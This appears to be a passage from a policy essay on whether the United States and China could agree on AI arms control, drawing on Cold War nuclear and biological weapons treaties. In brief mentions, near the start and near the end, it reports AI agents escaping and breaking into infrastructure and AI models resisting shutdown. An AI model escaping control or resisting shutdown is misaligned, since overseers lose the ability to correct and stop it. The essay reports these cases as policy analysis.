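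The companies seem to have taken the incidents most seriously. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all supported some kind of slowdown since then, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after further incidents. A company gives up more by pausing its own training than by only signing a statement, but it also has other reasons to pause, such as avoiding lawsuits and new laws.

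Governments have reacted less. According to the same article, neither the Trump administration nor Beijing is willing to slow down. They did agree on the AI incident channel, but in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either would convince the other that agents inside its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack.

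What the break-ins demonstrated to Chinese leaders is less clear. They could conclude that any country's agents might escape, including their own, that American companies are careless, or that American AI is now so good at hacking that China needs the same ability. Only the first conclusion favours joint limits. The Soviet government learned from Hiroshima that it needed a bomb quickly, and the sense of a shared danger came later. The danger of losing control has therefore been demonstrated on a small scale, mostly to people who build AI.

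### Who expects to win

For much of the 1940s and 1950s, American planners hoped that superiority would keep their country safe. The main agreements came after both sides could survive a first strike and retaliate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

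The United States still seeks safety by winning the AI race. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report carried by the Singapore news site AsiaOne. This makes sense if the danger is Chinese hackers, but it doesn't protect anyone from an American model that its own makers can't control, and hurrying to keep the lead may make such a model more likely.

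It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports that people in Washington told her stricter export controls would widen the lead and make a slowdown easier to accept. When she asked how wide it had to be, nobody had a clear answer. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, who argued instead that "every month counts" because the United States was only six to nine months ahead. Together, these arguments make a small lead a reason to hurry and a large one something to extend before slowing down.

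Qian thinks misleading comparisons add to American anxiety. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but the constraint on its AI companies is a shortage of advanced chips. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. She is probably right on both points, though a cautious official could reply that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised almost everyone in January 2025 and that there could be another such surprise.

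The Cold War condition that most clearly fails for AI is that a country can work out how much capability is enough for its security. In the 1960s Robert McNamara could calculate how many surviving warheads would deter a Soviet attack. No comparable calculation exists for AI, partly because nobody knows what a lead of a given size would allow a country to do. Qi also argues that the two countries' rivalry over AI is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, because each wants to use AI to change the balance in its own favour and not just to protect what it has.

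### How far behind China is

The superpowers agreed on the test ban in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in long-range forces, and signed SALT I in 1972, when the two sides were roughly equal. Equality therefore helped with limits on the size of forces but mattered less for a ban that stopped the same activity on both sides.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch's figure, because American companies often wait longer to release their best models.

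By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model leading by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). But a small difference in scores can take months to make up. Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a seven-month lag is about eight points, which is only 5% between two models that score around 160.

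The gap also depends on the task, so a Chinese model can be good enough for most customers and still be well behind in the skills that worry governments, such as hacking. When Bloomberg Businessweek had seven American and Chinese models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, most of the sites worked fully. Building the site cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was well below the newest leading models on tests of hacking ability.

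The gap may have widened more recently. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimated gap of up to nine months and a commercial index that scores the best American model at 65 and the best Chinese one at 47. The index's publisher had recently changed its method, which lowered Chinese scores somewhat. The article links the wider gap to tighter controls on rented chips and to new defences against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

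The United States and China are much further apart in computing power than in the quality of their models. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That alone should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, but distillation seems to cut that lead by about half. China's near-equality in models therefore depends partly on having American models to distill.

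This makes equal terms hard to define. Suppose the leading American company can spend 16 units of computing power on a training run and its Chinese rival can spend one. A cap of two units would bind only the Americans, and critics would say it favored China. Cutting both sides by half would leave the Americans with eight units and the Chinese with half a unit, and China would see the treaty as making its inferiority permanent. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for a similar reason, according to Boudreaux and colleagues. China is close enough to the United States to make racing attractive, but the two countries are too unequal for a simple ceiling like the one Ford and Brezhnev agreed to at Vladivostok.

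### What a rival can see

Large AI data centres can be seen from above, as missile silos could. According to Epoch AI, the largest one operating in September 2026 drew about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. It needs substations and cooling equipment that are hard to disguise. The fastest planned construction time Finke cites for a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) centre is 12 months, though builders finished one leading facility in about four. A rival should usually notice such a project before it opens, but perhaps only shortly before.

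A government determined to cheat could spread the work across many sites. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 946 megawatts will run about 630,000 chips. Divided among twenty sites, that is about 31,500 chips and 47 megawatts per site, which is not unusual for a commercial data centre. Training across distant sites is harder and somewhat slower, and China would have to take scarce chips from other work, but the twenty sites would be much easier to hide than one huge building.

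Companies can also rent chips abroad. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Reuters found them in public tender documents, so the count may miss organizations that sought access less openly.

National technical means can find many of the places where a violation might happen, but they can't show the violation itself. Even inspectors inside a building might not learn enough. Sullivan contrasts counting missiles with "counting algorithms", and adds that a single algorithm may have uses nobody has yet recognized.

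### The treaty without inspectors

Six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, their governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned biological weapons but gave neither side a good way to check whether the other was complying. Nixon had announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up its biological weapons unilaterally. His advisers considered them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also feared that a cheap means of mass killing would appeal to poorer states.

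The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Members promised never to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The same bacteria could therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant, depending on the amount and purpose. The convention set up no inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

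Soviet leaders enlarged their programme around the time they joined the convention. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. It did make some, which helped hide its weapons work. The whole programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at its height. Scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made up to 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production, according to its former director, Ken Alibek.

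On 2 April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation the following year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had argued for the American ban on biological weapons in 1969, found this plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city. They mapped where the victims had been on 2 April and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

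Western governments got firm evidence of the wider programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for medical research, but their hosts denied any weapons work. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the convention, arguing that they would not detect violations and would expose commercial secrets.

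The violation had lasted about 15 years before a defector exposed it. Without inspections, the honest side couldn't prove its innocence either. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too.

AI resembles biological weapons more than missiles in several ways. The same staff and equipment can serve permitted and forbidden purposes, so a forbidden project can be hidden inside a legitimate business. Dodge and Hochberg write that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon. A trained model can also be copied from a single file, much as a laboratory can grow tonnes of bacteria from one vial.

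But training a leading model still takes far more specialized equipment than growing anthrax. Only a few companies in the world can make the most advanced chips, and governments could in principle register and track them, which they can't do with ordinary fermenters. The convention also failed partly because its negotiators chose not to include inspectors. An agreement on AI could include them, although they may leave with suspicions that the host denies, as happened on the 1991 visits.

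The comparison therefore depends on what the limit covers. A ban on new data centres above a certain size would be closer to the freeze on missile silos. A ban on keeping a copy of a certain kind of model, or on training one in an existing data centre, would be much closer to the Biological Weapons Convention.

Cheating would also matter more with AI. The United States had given up germ weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention and still had its nuclear forces, so the Soviet breach did little harm to its security. A country that stopped AI development while its rival secretly continued could fall behind in military and economic power, so it would need to detect the cheating within months.

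### Companies and open models

During the Cold War, the two superpowers owned the great majority of nuclear weapons, and soldiers under government orders guarded them. Private companies built missiles, but they could not do what AI companies can do with a model, which is test it on a foreign website or publish it for anyone to copy.

Several private companies are competing to develop AI in the United States. Sullivan lists this among the main differences from arms control, because talks would have to include many people outside the two governments. But only a few companies can train the most capable models so far, and their governments could choose to regulate them.

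The spread of open-weight models is a harder problem. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained models, so anyone with enough computing power can run and change them. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. That is shorter than China's average lag of seven months because it covers only recent models and not all open models are Chinese.

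Most Chinese AI companies publish their best models, as 80,000 Hours notes. American businesses such as Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted Chinese models, and a San Francisco start-up told Bloomberg Businessweek that switching had cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000. Beijing would give up a good deal of influence if it told its companies to stop publishing.

Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. 80,000 Hours expects China to have a comparable model within months. If the Chinese developer publishes that model, neither the American nor the Chinese government can take it back, and any later agreement between them would not affect the thousands of copies already made. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues on the AI race, considers the spread of such abilities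 to individuals and small groups a greater threat than war between major powers.

The United States and China have a reason to cooperate because both fear terrorists getting advanced models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a similar basis, but it limited materials that few countries could make, while anyone can copy a published model for almost nothing.

### Whether talks can keep up

SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, and some of the weapons technology changed in that time. The United States deployed its first land-based missiles with multiple warheads in June 1970, seven months after the talks opened, and the agreement didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Its limits on silos and radars still made sense when the two sides signed it, because both had changed little since the talks began.

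AI is changing faster. Epoch AI finds that its capability index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the index would rise 35 points during a negotiation as long as SALT I, which took two and a half years. A threshold that the negotiators proposed at the first meeting would probably be obsolete by the time they finished.

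Governments haven't become any faster at reaching agreements. The single sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that the United States and China agreed on in 2024 took more than a year. Sullivan attributes the delay to Chinese officials' scepticism of American proposals to reduce risks, and to Russia's opposition to similar wording elsewhere, which meant that China had to differ openly with Moscow to agree with Washington. The governments agreed on the AI incident channel in four months, but only because they left its details for later.

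In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether speed is itself dangerous. Kreps argues that rivals are most likely to misjudge each other during a long period when neither knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage answers that racing makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. The badly configured tests of 2026 fit his view better, although a careful company can also make such mistakes. The race is also less open than Kreps's argument requires, since companies keep important models to themselves for months.

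Slow diplomacy would matter less if an agreement set up a procedure for revising limits instead of fixing them in the text. The two governments would then have to trust that procedure, and its job would be much harder than that of SALT's private commission, which only discussed doubtful cases.

| Condition | In the Cold War | For advanced AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides believed in the danger | Yes, openly by the 1960s | For accidents and misuse, but not clearly for catastrophe |
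| The danger had been demonstrated | Yes, in 1945 | On a small scale, mainly to AI companies |
| Neither expected to escape it by winning | Mostly, from the mid-1960s | No |
| Capabilities were roughly equal | From about 1970 | Fairly close in models, far apart in computing power |
| Violations could be seen | For missiles, but not for germ weapons | For large data centres, but not for what happens inside |
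| Few actors, under state control | Yes | Few companies lead, but they are private and others follow within months |
| Technology was slow enough for talks | Mostly | For simple arrangements, but probably not for a detailed treaty |

### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg oppose any arms control for AI. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains whenever a treaty slows everyone else. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, software and skilled people. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote their section on the state of AI, which contains much of their argument that verification is almost impossible. The ideas came from a conversation between Claude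 and one of the two, and deserve an answer in any case.

History supports part of their case. They call the Soviet record of compliance extremely poor, and the Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention was worse than any they describe. But the Soviet Union largely kept to the launcher limits in both SALT agreements, even though SALT II never took effect. It seems to have complied best with limits that American satellites could check. This suggests that the United States shouldn't accept limits on China that it can't verify, which is less sweeping than a rule against arms control.

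Their point about who gains from a slowdown is weaker than it looks. Chinese companies learn from American models, so slowing American development would give them less to learn from. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. If American companies waited an extra six months before releasing new models, their Chinese competitors might lose about six months of material to copy, and the gap would change little. Restricting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

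ChinaTalk concludes from this that the United States could regulate its own companies without an agreement. This conclusion is strongest for a short or moderate slowdown. If American companies stopped completely for two years, Chinese companies would probably catch up and then continue, more slowly, on their own.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also has a gap, because denying chips to China does nothing about AI models resisting shutdown in American laboratories. Dodge and Hochberg take the evidence of such behaviour seriously, and even write of systems developing "a mind of their own". Their plan also relies on the United States tracking chips around the world, which they say it does badly now. If it learned to track them well, the same methods could help verify a treaty, at least outside China.

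### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Many researchers think the nuclear comparison is wrong, and Hatz lists their main objections. Nuclear weapons are one kind of military equipment, while AI is a general technology used across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private developers matter much more, experts disagree about the risks, and progress is fast and unpredictable. Most of these differences correspond to conditions in the table that do not hold for AI, so the critics are right that a nuclear treaty could not be applied to AI just by changing a few words.

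Hatz replies that most researchers don't use the comparison in that way. They borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe how AI differs, learn from policies that failed, and use the radical proposals of the 1940s to justify discussing equally ambitious ones now. Toby Ord, for example, draws a lesson from the Soviet spies who got through the atomic bomb project's security. He concludes that a country which plans to leave safety work until just before it builds powerful AI won't have time for it, because its rivals will be too close behind.

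There is good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't support any one policy. Within a few years, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy and began a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Politicians who compare AI to the bomb have often wanted a new Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb first.

Supporters of arms control can also point out that governments created some of the Cold War's favourable conditions. In 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests, and the United States then spent heavily on seismology so that it could tell explosions from earthquakes. Satellites that could count silos came soon afterwards and made it possible to verify SALT I.

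Something similar may be possible for AI. Finke describes a proposal in which the signatories would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt the others' development by withholding its key. He doesn't assume such a system will exist. Engineers would have to show that no government could bypass the keys or use them for sabotage, and Washington would have to let Beijing hold a key to data centres that have cost American companies hundreds of billions of dollars. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that even an ordinary arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
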